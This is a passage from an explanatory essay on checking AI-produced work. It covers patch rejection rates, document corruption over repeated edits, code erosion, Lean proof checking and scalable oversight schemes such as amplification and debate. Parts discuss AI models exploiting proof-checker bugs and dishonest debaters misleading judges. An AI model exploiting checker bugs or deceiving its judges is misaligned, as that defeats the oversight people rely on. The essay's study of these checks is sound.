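That estimate adjusts for how strict or inconsistent maintainers can be. They also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%.

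Neither study sorts its reasons for rejection by how much of the codebase a reviewer has to know, but their descriptions allow a rough division.

| Problem | Where a reviewer could see it |
| --- | --- |
| The patch doesn't solve the problem | Usually in the patch, given a description of the problem |
| The code is verbose or hard to read | In the patch |
| Tests or documentation are missing | In the patch, given the project's rules |
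| The code departs from the project's conventions | In the patch if the conventions are written down, otherwise only by comparison with similar code |
| The patch rewrites something the project already has | Only in the wider codebase |
| The patch breaks other code | Only in the wider codebase |

Most of the problems the 2025 study found belong in the upper half of the table. All four patches that passed the project's tests included too few new tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the project's tests had missed.

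One of the four also had a problem of the wider kind. The task was to cut a piece out of a string without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores in several parts. The project already had a function for counting such characters, `numGraphemeClusters`, but the agent wrote its own code to find and count them. The new code worked, and nothing in the patch shows that it was unnecessary.

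The 2026 study gives the share of rejections for each reason only in a chart. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Simon Ritter, an engineer at the software company Azul, told LeadDev that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. If he is right, most of the rejections don't show that reviewers need to see the whole codebase. Someone who read the patch carefully, along with a description of the problem and the project's rules, could have found many of the faults.

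However, the low number of breakages may understate how often AI-written changes break other code. The automated tests also check that existing features still work, so they had already removed many of the patches that broke something. The maintainers couldn't run any tests, so they may have missed breakages that the automated tests didn't cover. The tasks were also small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves less room for conflict with distant code.

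The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had one attempt with no feedback, so current agents that can revise their work would probably do better. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

A maintainer might reasonably merge the emoji patch once its tests and documentation were in order, since one duplicate function does little harm. Repeating that decision over hundreds of pull requests can leave a codebase with many versions of the same function.

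## Documents and codebases that worsen over many edits

Documents can also get worse through a series of edits that each look acceptable. Suppose a treasurer has an AI model split the accounts by category on Monday, reformat them on Wednesday and merge them again on Friday. If a payment of $410 becomes $140 during these edits, the treasurer can find the error only by going back to Monday's version.

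### Edits that should cancel out

This kind of damage is hard to measure because an edited document is supposed to change. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) solved this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by using pairs of editing instructions in which the second reverses the first. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, appeared in April 2026 and covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation.

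One of the test documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first instruction is to split the ledger into files, one for each category of expense. The second is to merge the files into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage. Each instruction goes to a fresh session, so the model doesn't have the original when it merges the files.

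A program specific to each domain then scores the restored document against the original, ignoring harmless differences. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not.

Suppose the original ledger has 200 entries, and the restored one has 190 and scores 85%. The ten missing entries are 5% of the total, so deletion accounts for 5 points of the 15-point loss, and errors in the remaining entries account for the other 10. By this calculation, deletion caused at least 70% of the loss for the weakest models but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An owner might notice that a document has shrunk, but wrong entries are harder to spot.

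Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on 310 sets of real documents. Each run had ten round trips, or 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with an average score of 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 73.1% and GPT-5.4 with 71.5%. These three were among the best models of the time, and their average loss was 25%. Across all 19 models, it was about 50%.

The results varied widely by domain. Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98% on Python code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains.

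The scores measure how well a model preserves content, not how well it edits. A model that carries out only half of an instruction can score higher because it has less to undo. An LLM judge found that models had only partly carried out about 17% of the instructions it checked.

### Is the loss steady?

If every edit preserves 98.6% of what was there before, 20 edits preserve

0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.754.

A loss of 1.4% per edit, which a user could easily overlook, would therefore be enough to produce the headline result. But the measured scores follow a different curve:

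| Edits | Steady loss of 1.4% per edit | Average of the three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 91.0% |
| 10 | 86.8% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 75.4% | 75.2% |

The models lost 4.9 points in the first two edits and only 0.6 in the last two. If the initial rate had continued, the final score would have been about 61%. In a longer test, GPT-5.4 still scored 58.7% after 100 edits, while a steady loss of 1.4% per edit would have left 24%.

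One reason for the slowdown is that most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so later round trips reused earlier ones. When Laban and colleagues repeated a single pair ten times, GPT-5.4 finished with 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the pairs varied. A person who keeps asking for new kinds of edits might see less of a slowdown.

The average loss can also slow down even when each document keeps losing content at the same rate. Suppose half of the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 10% of what remains in every round trip. On average, 95% of the content is left after one round trip and 67% after ten, while a steady 5% loss would leave 60% after ten. The average loss slows because the fragile documents have less left to lose.

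### A few bad edits do most of the damage

The average also doesn't show what happens to individual documents. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if the score drops by at least 10 points.

| Model | Runs with a critical failure | Average points lost per run | Points lost in critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.7% | 30.9 | 26.6 |
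| GPT-5.4 | 55.2% | 32.7 | 26.4 |

The points lost add up to slightly more than the final loss because scores sometimes recover. Critical failures account for 81% to 86% of the damage from these three models. Most of Gemini's runs had no critical failures, but the runs that had them lost about 50 points to them on average. Most of this damage came from large steps, so it isn't drift as defined here.

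A critical failure is a bad round trip, which may come from many small mistakes rather than one large one. For example, a model could lose 10 points by getting 30 ledger entries slightly wrong in a single merge.

If the damage came in small steps, a reviewer who compared each version only with the one before could approve all 20 edits and still lose a quarter of the document. A rule that allowed 2% of unrequested change per edit would never stop a loss of 1.4% per edit.

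A severe failure is easier to see, but only for someone who checks the edit that caused it. If the model ruins a ledger in the seventh edit, versions 19 and 20 both contain the damage, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. A reviewer who checks one edit in five at random has a 20% chance of checking the seventh.

Comparing the versions before and after an edit can be hard. Splitting a ledger into files moves every line, so an ordinary diff marks everything as changed. GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower on edits that involved splitting, merging or classifying than on more local ones.

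### Code that works but gets harder to change

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies how code changes when agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, an agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but it has no memory of previous sessions and can't see the tests.

One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes the first version for Python alone may have to rewrite much of it later.

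The benchmark measures two kinds of decline. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every added condition. If SLOC(f) is the number of lines of source code in function f, then

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions.

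*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

verbosity = lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both / all lines.

In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line `main` function with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) of 13. By the eighth stage, the function had grown to 240 lines and a CC of 92. To see the effect on erosion, suppose the rest of the program consists of small functions, each with 16 lines and a CC of 4, and that their number grows from 20 to 40.

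| | First stage | Eighth stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass of `main` | 13 × √38 ≈ 80 | 92 × √240 ≈ 1,425 |
| Mass of the other functions | 20 × 16 = 320 | 40 × 16 = 640 |
| Erosion | 80 / 400 = 0.20 | 1,425 / 2,065 = 0.69 |

Much of the growth came from repetition. The final `main` handles seven options and has two nearly identical branches for each, such as one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. A reviewer who looked only at the newest pair would find that it matched the surrounding code.

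Verbosity, the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated, can also rise unnoticed. Suppose a 200-line program has 40 wasteful lines and no duplicates, so its verbosity is 0.20. To support another language, the agent copies a clean 20-line function and changes a few names. The program now has 220 lines, of which 40 are wasteful and 40 are duplicates (the original function and its copy), so its verbosity is 80/220, or 0.36.

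The new function may work perfectly and pass every test. Splitting `main` into small functions without changing what the program does would reduce erosion, but the test results would stay the same. The tests can't detect erosion because they check only the program's behavior.

In the benchmark, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python projects. Part of the gap may reflect the kind of project, since the human projects had been maintained over time, while the agents built each program in a few large steps.

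Even the best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages. It passed all the tests for the new features at 28.1% of stages, but in nearly half of those cases it failed at least one test from an earlier stage. A reviewer who ran only the new tests would have missed these failures.

Newer models provide clearer evidence that code can erode while it still works. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four of them on 35 SlopCodeBench problems and describes the pass rates as near saturation. Yet the final programs by one of the four, GPT-6 Luna, had an average erosion of 0.70, even though the model received a general reminder after its changes.

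### Does erosion hurt the next change?

In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next stage (−0.02) and a weak one with that stage's cost (0.17). Program length predicted both better.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* by giving agents series of three maintenance tasks from real Python projects. The agents did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own.

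Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code, mainly because of old errors. In two-thirds of cases, their own code already failed tests from an earlier task. When it passed all of those tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents did about as well as with the developers' code. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in favour of their own code, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 6.1.

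In one series of tasks, an agent split input into lines incorrectly in the first, then reused the faulty logic in the second and failed both. It solved the second when it started from the developers' code instead of its own. A reviewer who read only the second change could mistake the reuse for good practice.

Three tasks may be too few for erosion to cause trouble, since the developers' own solutions typically changed only 17 lines. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), however, found added difficulties in chains of two changes. Standard measures of code quality explained these difficulties poorly, and the clearest sign in the code was a subtle change in behaviour. This finding is compatible with Pan and colleagues' result if existing tests miss some of those behaviour changes.

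### Comparing with the original

Reviewers can limit drift by comparing each new version with the original instead of the previous version. If a reviewer allows 2% unrequested change per edit, 20 edits can change up to 40% of a document. If the reviewer applies the same limit to the comparison with the original, the total unrequested change stays within 2%. This comparison would also reveal facts that become vague when a model keeps rewriting a summary.

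It is hard to tell which changes someone requested. A treasurer who asks for a ledger in euros expects every amount to change, so a list of differences would contain the whole ledger. DELEGATE-52 avoids this problem because its edits cancel out, but most real edits don't.

A language model could separate the requested changes from the unrequested ones, but it may not be reliable. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well restored documents matched their originals. For pairs of similar length, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the scores from the domain programs. LLM judges tended to overrate damaged documents that looked much like the original. A judge might do better if it had to check specific entries instead of giving an overall rating.

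### Checks after every edit

Another remedy is to check automatically that certain properties stay the same after an edit. When a model splits a ledger, for example, a program can quickly verify that the number of entries and the total amount haven't changed. This would catch the payment that went from $410 to $140, but it wouldn't detect an error if the model swapped the descriptions of two payments, since that affects neither the count nor the total.

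For software, Pan and colleagues recommend that agents make sure all earlier tests still pass before treating a change as complete. Their results support this, although the agents in the study couldn't see the tests that revealed the old errors.

*PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for editing AI-drafted papers that confines each edit to a small stretch of text and undoes it if the paper then fails to compile or fails a check of its evidence. In a test on 24 short manuscripts with planted faults, the system scored 1.00 for preservation, compared with 0.00 without these safeguards. The test didn't cover full-length papers.

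Protecting the rest of a document from changes can create contradictions, however. If an edit raises the budget in section 2 and the system changes nothing else, section 9 will still give the old figure. *LEDGER* (2026) addresses this with a map of how passages depend on one another. An editing agent uses the map to find distant text that its change affects.

A system can also keep the model from retyping information that shouldn't change. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) compared two versions of a flight-search assistant. In one, the model rewrote the table of flights after every request. In the other, a program stored the table and the model only chose the filters, such as "afternoon departures". The first version gave a fully correct table in 45.7% of turns and the second in 92.3%.

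In a test that varied only the number of rows, the share of tables rewritten correctly fell from 83% with five rows to 6% with 100. Errors also carried over, because each rewritten table became the input for the next request. The version that stored the table could still apply the wrong filter, but it couldn't alter a fare. Storing the content suits tables better than prose, because editing prose often means rewriting it.

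Giving a model tools doesn't guarantee that it will use them this way. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 finished with 68.3% when it could run code and edit files, compared with 71.5% when it wrote out the new version directly. Even with the tools, it wrote out files itself about as often as it used code to change them. Microsoft Research's May 2026 clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, points out that this set-up was simple and that production systems can reduce the damage with repeated verification, but gives no figures for how much.

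### Restructuring and newer models

Programmers usually deal with erosion by restructuring code, and agents can do the same when they get specific instructions. In one of Chapados and colleagues' experiments, a program measured the code after each change, listed every edited function with a CC above 6 and asked the agent to simplify it. These are the approximate levels of erosion at the end of the SlopCodeBench problems:

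| Model | General reminder | Reminder with measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | 0.004 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | 0.001 |

Much of this improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones. When the researchers merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, just 8% to 18% of the difference remained for the first three models. The code did become somewhat simpler, with 14% to 21% less total branching. Correctness didn't clearly improve, and the researchers couldn't rule out a small loss when they added test coverage reports.

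Instructions given in advance were less effective. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid oversized functions and other bad habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The code started out better but usually kept eroding. Neither study tested a clean-up every few stages, which would take less work than a check after every change.

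Newer models preserve documents much better than old ones. GPT-4o scored 14.7% on DELEGATE-52, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. The test covers no model released after March 2026, so current ones probably lose less. In Hoang's test, a stronger model could handle larger tables before its accuracy collapsed. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share of correct tables from 46% to 72%, but each turn cost five times as much, and the cheaper model still did better when a program stored the table.

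People may also give better models longer documents and more edits, which could offset part of the gain in accuracy. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of documents of about 10,000 tokens. Critical failures become rarer as models improve, so someone who has checked 15 good edits in a row may not check the sixteenth.

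## Machine-checked proofs, where every step can be checked alone

Long formal proofs can be reviewed in parts because each step can be checked alone. Mathematicians write them in the language of a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step. The proof assistant Lean has become central to AI mathematics, and models now use it to write proofs far too long for people to read. Anthropic's formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which would take ten months to read at two seconds a line without a break. A computer can check it, but needs to be powerful. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a mathematician's attempt, which ran out of memory and had to be moved to a borrowed machine with 96 cores.

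### Three lemmas in Lean

A *lemma* is a small result that helps to prove a larger one. These three are about the natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on:

```lean
theorem doubling (k : Nat) (h : 1 ≤ k) : k + 1 ≤ 2 * k := by omega

theorem gap (a b : Nat) (h : b < a) : 1 ≤ a - b := by omega

theorem combined (a b : Nat) (h : b < a) : (a - b) + 1 ≤ 2 * (a - b) :=
  doubling (a - b) (gap a b h)
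```

Each lemma has a name, an exact statement and, after `:=`, a proof. According to `doubling`, if k is at least 1, then k + 1 is at most 2k. According to `gap`, if a is greater than b, then a − b is at least 1. The proof of `combined` applies `doubling` to a − b, using `gap` to show that a − b is at least 1. For example, if a is 7 and b is 4, then a − b is 3, and 3 + 1 is at most 6.

The word `omega` calls a procedure that searches for proofs of simple arithmetic facts. The procedure doesn't have to be trusted, because a small program called the *kernel* checks every proof it finds. To check `combined`, the kernel needs the statements of `doubling` and `gap` but not their proofs. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this compositionality. Once a result is in Lean's library, anyone can build on it without understanding its proof, because Lean checks that they apply it correctly.

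### The same argument in prose

Suppose a long paper makes a similar argument in words:

- Section 2: "For every natural number k, k + 1 is at most 2k."
- Section 5: "If a is at least b, then a − b is a natural number."
- Section 9: "So if a is at least b, (a − b) + 1 is at most 2(a − b)."

If a and b are both 5, the conclusion is that 1 is at most 0. Yet three reviewers with one section each could approve all of it. Some mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1 and others at 0. Section 2 is true if the numbers start at 1, section 5 is true if they start at 0, and a reviewer would naturally assume the convention that makes the section correct. Section 9 follows from the other two as they are worded. The error is global because "natural number" changes meaning between sections 2 and 5.

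In Lean, `Nat` means the same thing in every lemma. If the author leaves the condition 1 ≤ k out of `doubling`, the lemma is false when k is 0, so it has no valid proof. If the author keeps the condition but lets a equal b in `combined`, `gap` no longer applies, and Lean reports an error on the line that uses it. Both errors can therefore be found by checking a single step, without reading the whole proof.

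### Why valid steps make a valid proof

A proof can be written as a list of statements S₁, …, Sₙ, each of which is an axiom (a basic assumption) or is derived from earlier ones. If the axioms are true but the final statement is false, the list has a first false statement, Sᵢ. Everything before Sᵢ is true, and a valid step can't lead from true statements to a false one, so the step to Sᵢ is invalid. The kernel would reject that step without checking the rest of the proof.

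The argument holds only if each statement relies only on earlier ones. Two lemmas that relied on each other could both be false, and Lean doesn't allow such circles. The statements must also include everything that later steps rely on. The shop's `discount` function failed this condition because it returned a plain number, and nothing in the code recorded whether that number was a percentage or a fraction. If the developers had declared the two as different types, an ordinary type checker could have flagged the billing line. Software can therefore get part of the benefit without a full proof.

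Lean accepts a proof only if every step passes, the same requirement that made DeepSeek-v3 reject so many sound book summaries. This requirement is practical in Lean only because the kernel follows fixed rules. A checker that wrongly rejected one line in a million, at random, would pass a correct proof of 13 million lines only about twice in a million attempts.

### When the checker has a bug

The kernel is itself a program and can contain mistakes. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check one of the parts when it processed a certain kind of definition. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

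Cautious users also run a second, independently written checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The main independent checker, nanoda, also accepted the false proof, but only in an outdated version with an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. The false proof needed a different bug in each program to pass both, which is some evidence that a second checker makes cheating harder.

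Lean now comes with four additional checkers, de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner reports that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who supervised the work, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

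### Whether the theorem is the right one

A kernel can establish that a formal statement is true, but not that it is the statement the author meant. Xena Project recommends four questions for anyone who hears that Lean has checked a proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026) summarises them, and only one needs a judgment about meaning:

| Question | Example of a failure | How to answer it |
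| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the formal statement match the printed one? | The formal theorem covers only a special case | Read the statement and its definitions |
| Does the code compile? | A step doesn't follow | Run Lean |
| Does the proof use only accepted axioms? | The file assumes the result it should prove | Ask Lean for a list of the axioms |
| Does a second kernel agree? | The proof exploits a bug in the main kernel | Run another checker |

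Artificial Wasteland, a small website, asked these questions about the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

Some wrong statements are easy to catch because no proof of them will compile. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This statement compiles in Lean, but it can't be proved because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0.

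A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author rules out zero but also mistakenly adds the condition that a is greater than c. Then aⁿ alone is greater than cⁿ, so the equation can't hold. Lean would accept a short proof, and a careless reader might think Lean had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

Something similar but much subtler happened with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof and published its findings in November 2026. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is whether it proves the theorem that was announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit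 too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) shows a more harmless mismatch. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps for n variables. OpenAI's algorithm, which Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), has a running time dominated by

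2^O(n log log n / √log n).

Divided by n, this exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c.

The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, since the weaker bound still grows more slowly than any 2^(cn). Lean has therefore verified that ETH is false, but not the paper's exact bound. That bound has no practical use. Szeider calculates that the version of the algorithm that achieves it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

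Anthropic published its own refutation of ETH. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's paper as saying that AI models compared the Lean version with the printed proof, without a mechanical check that the two matched. Lean did check the proof's steps, so the headline applies only to this comparison. But a model that misunderstood a definition while writing might misunderstand it again while comparing.

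OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and the Xena Project found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper could easily assume that it does.

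### How much is left to read

Comparing statements is still much less work than reading proofs. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement depends on over 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 of them, or 2%, contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Someone has to read those lines carefully, but the kernel can check the rest.

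That 2% has to be read almost as a whole, because a definition may look reasonable until the reader sees how another definition uses it. The Xena Project post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the theorem. The post treats the proof itself as the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a theorem that gives a complete list, since a wrong entry would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. A proof would be weaker evidence for a result like the one about Yang–Mills theory, where the mistake made the theorem easier to prove.

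Other faults have nothing to do with whether the theorem is true. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which its construction rests. The kernel can't detect this because credit doesn't affect a proof's validity. Checking every step also doesn't explain the result. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student he spent many hours verifying a handwritten proof but had no intuition for it when his adviser asked. Within days of the ETH announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result.

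### Checking a proof by sampling it

A kernel reads the entire proof, but in principle a checker could read almost none of it. In 1992, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and four other computer scientists proved the PCP theorem, named after *probabilistically checkable proofs*. Anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it in a longer form that a checker tests by reading a few randomly chosen bits, the same number however long the proof is. If the claim is true and the proof is properly rewritten, the checker always accepts. If the claim is false, the checker rejects at least half of the time, no matter what the supposed proof contains. Twenty independent tests would all accept a false claim less than once in a million times.

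Sampling works badly on an ordinary proof. If one line in 1,000 is wrong, a random line reveals the mistake 0.1% of the time. The rewriting spreads any mistake over a large part of the text. To see how, take a list of 1,000 numbers and use them as the coefficients of a polynomial:

p(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₉₉₉x⁹⁹⁹.

The next step is to write a table of p(x) for every x from 0 to 1,000,002, keeping only the remainder after division by the prime 1,000,003. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most 999 values of x. Changing one number in the original list therefore changes at least 999,004 of the table's 1,000,003 entries, so comparing the old and new tables at one random x reveals the change 99.9% of the time.

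This is only one ingredient. A cheat could fill the table with values that come from no polynomial, or correctly encode a proof that contains an invalid step. A full construction also tests whether the table is close to a real encoding, and it turns the rules of proof into equations, combined so that one broken rule makes many of them fail. Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the theorem. Irit Dinur later found a simpler one, which treats the proof being checked as a network of small constraints. If the claim is false, any attempted proof violates at least one constraint. Each round of rewriting the network roughly doubles the share of constraints that must fail, so ten rounds turn one in a million into about one in a thousand. Further rounds raise the share to a fixed level at which a few samples can detect a violation.

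Related theorems inspired debate protocols for supervising AI, but the sampling method doesn't work on ordinary reports. A contradiction between two sections of a forty-section report appears only in those two, so a reviewer who reads five sections at random has a 1.3% chance of seeing both. Encoding the report as a table wouldn't help. The table would reveal changes to a copy, but a report whose planned spending exceeds its budget can be encoded just as well as a sound one. The PCP theorem requires exact rules that every false claim must break somewhere. Someone could write such a rule for a budget, but not for a misleading emphasis or a missing theme.

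Code runs by exact rules, so a sampled proof can show that a program produced a certain output. For the shop, it could show that the program charges the member $199.70. It couldn't show that the right price was $170 unless someone had written that requirement into the claim, which the checker has to read in full.

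## Oversight that combines judgments on parts

Companies train AI models partly on human judgments, so that the models produce more of what the judges approve. This works only if the judges can tell good work from bad. *Scalable oversight* means supervising work that is too large or too hard for one person to judge, usually with help from other AI models. OpenAI's book experiment was an early trial. Three proposals from 2018 shaped the field, and each replaces a judgment too hard for anyone to make with smaller ones that people can manage.

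### Iterated amplification

Suppose a city asks an AI model which of two designs for a transit system is better. It could take ten years to find out whether the answer was right. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use this example to explain *iterated amplification*. A person, H, asks copies of the model, X, narrower questions, such as what each design would cost and what could go wrong with it. The training repeats four steps:

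1. H receives a question and divides it into sub-questions.
2. Copies of X answer the sub-questions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X learns to give that final answer directly.

At first X answers at random, so H can handle only easy questions. Once X has learned those, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those too. To save human time, another model learns to imitate H's part of the work.

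The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. X can learn from even a small gain, such as ten copies together doing 10% better than one.

H may not be able to read a hundred-page design, so long documents require the further assumption that a question can be divided into sub-questions about smaller and smaller parts, until each concerns an isolated fact. An example is "How much does section 2 allow for staff?" It is much harder to divide "Does anything in this document contradict anything else?", because H would need to know which facts to ask for.

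Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model added up a function over every input that matched a pattern such as `0**1**`, where each star can be 0 or 1. The sub-questions replaced the first star with 0 and then with 1, and the last step added the two totals. Dividing the task this way loses nothing, because the last step needs only the totals. The model learned such tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a program divided the tasks in place of H, so the tests don't show whether people can divide real tasks, as the researchers point out.

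### Recursive reward modelling

A *reward model* learns from human feedback to predict how a person would rate an output. Another model, the agent, is then trained to get high ratings from it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes repeating this process on harder and harder tasks. People train a first agent on something they can judge without help. That agent helps them judge the work of a second agent, which helps them judge the work of a third.

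One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to give it one rating takes a long time, so assistants summarise the plot and the characters' development, check the spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. The user rates the novel with the help of these reports.

The proposal assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. It also requires a complete list of what to judge. Leike and colleagues warn that if the user leaves out some aspect of the work, training may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. None of the assistants they name compares a character's eye colour in chapter 2 with that in chapter 38. The user could add an assistant that looks for contradictions, but to train it, someone would have to judge whether it found them all.

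Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list and another look for gaps in it. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger ones in the next. For example, if the plot summary leaves out a murder, the user may reward a novel in which nobody investigates the murder.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called *debate*, in which two AI models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If the answer is a 100-page report, the judge reads only the small parts that the debaters show.

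A debate can be short because it follows only one line of disagreement. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are among the first 2⁴⁰ whole numbers (about a trillion). She also has to state how many fall in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice then divides it again. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

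Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An early test in a simple setting supported this. The judge, a small neural network, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time if the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if that debater could change its answer.

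The three proposals divide and recombine the work differently:

| Proposal | Who divides the task | How the answers come together | What has to hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated amplification | The person, or a model that imitates the person | The person combines the answers to the sub-questions | The answers contain everything that matters to the original question |
| Recursive reward modelling | The user, possibly with an agent's help | The user gives one rating after reading the assistants' reports | The reports cover everything that matters |
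| Debate | The debaters, by choosing what to dispute | The last disputed point decides the winner | A debater can find the flaw and reduce it to something the judge can follow |

Irving and colleagues were already worried about judgments that rest on several lines of evidence. One debater can summarise all the evidence and the other can attack any part of the summary. The researchers note that this works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, as the prime counts do, but may not give the right result in general.

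### Judges who see one step

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people who each see only a little of a problem can solve it together. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested it with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and built a short argument for the claim from sub-claims and quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then evaluated a single step without seeing the rest of the argument or the full review, and the argument passed only if every step passed.

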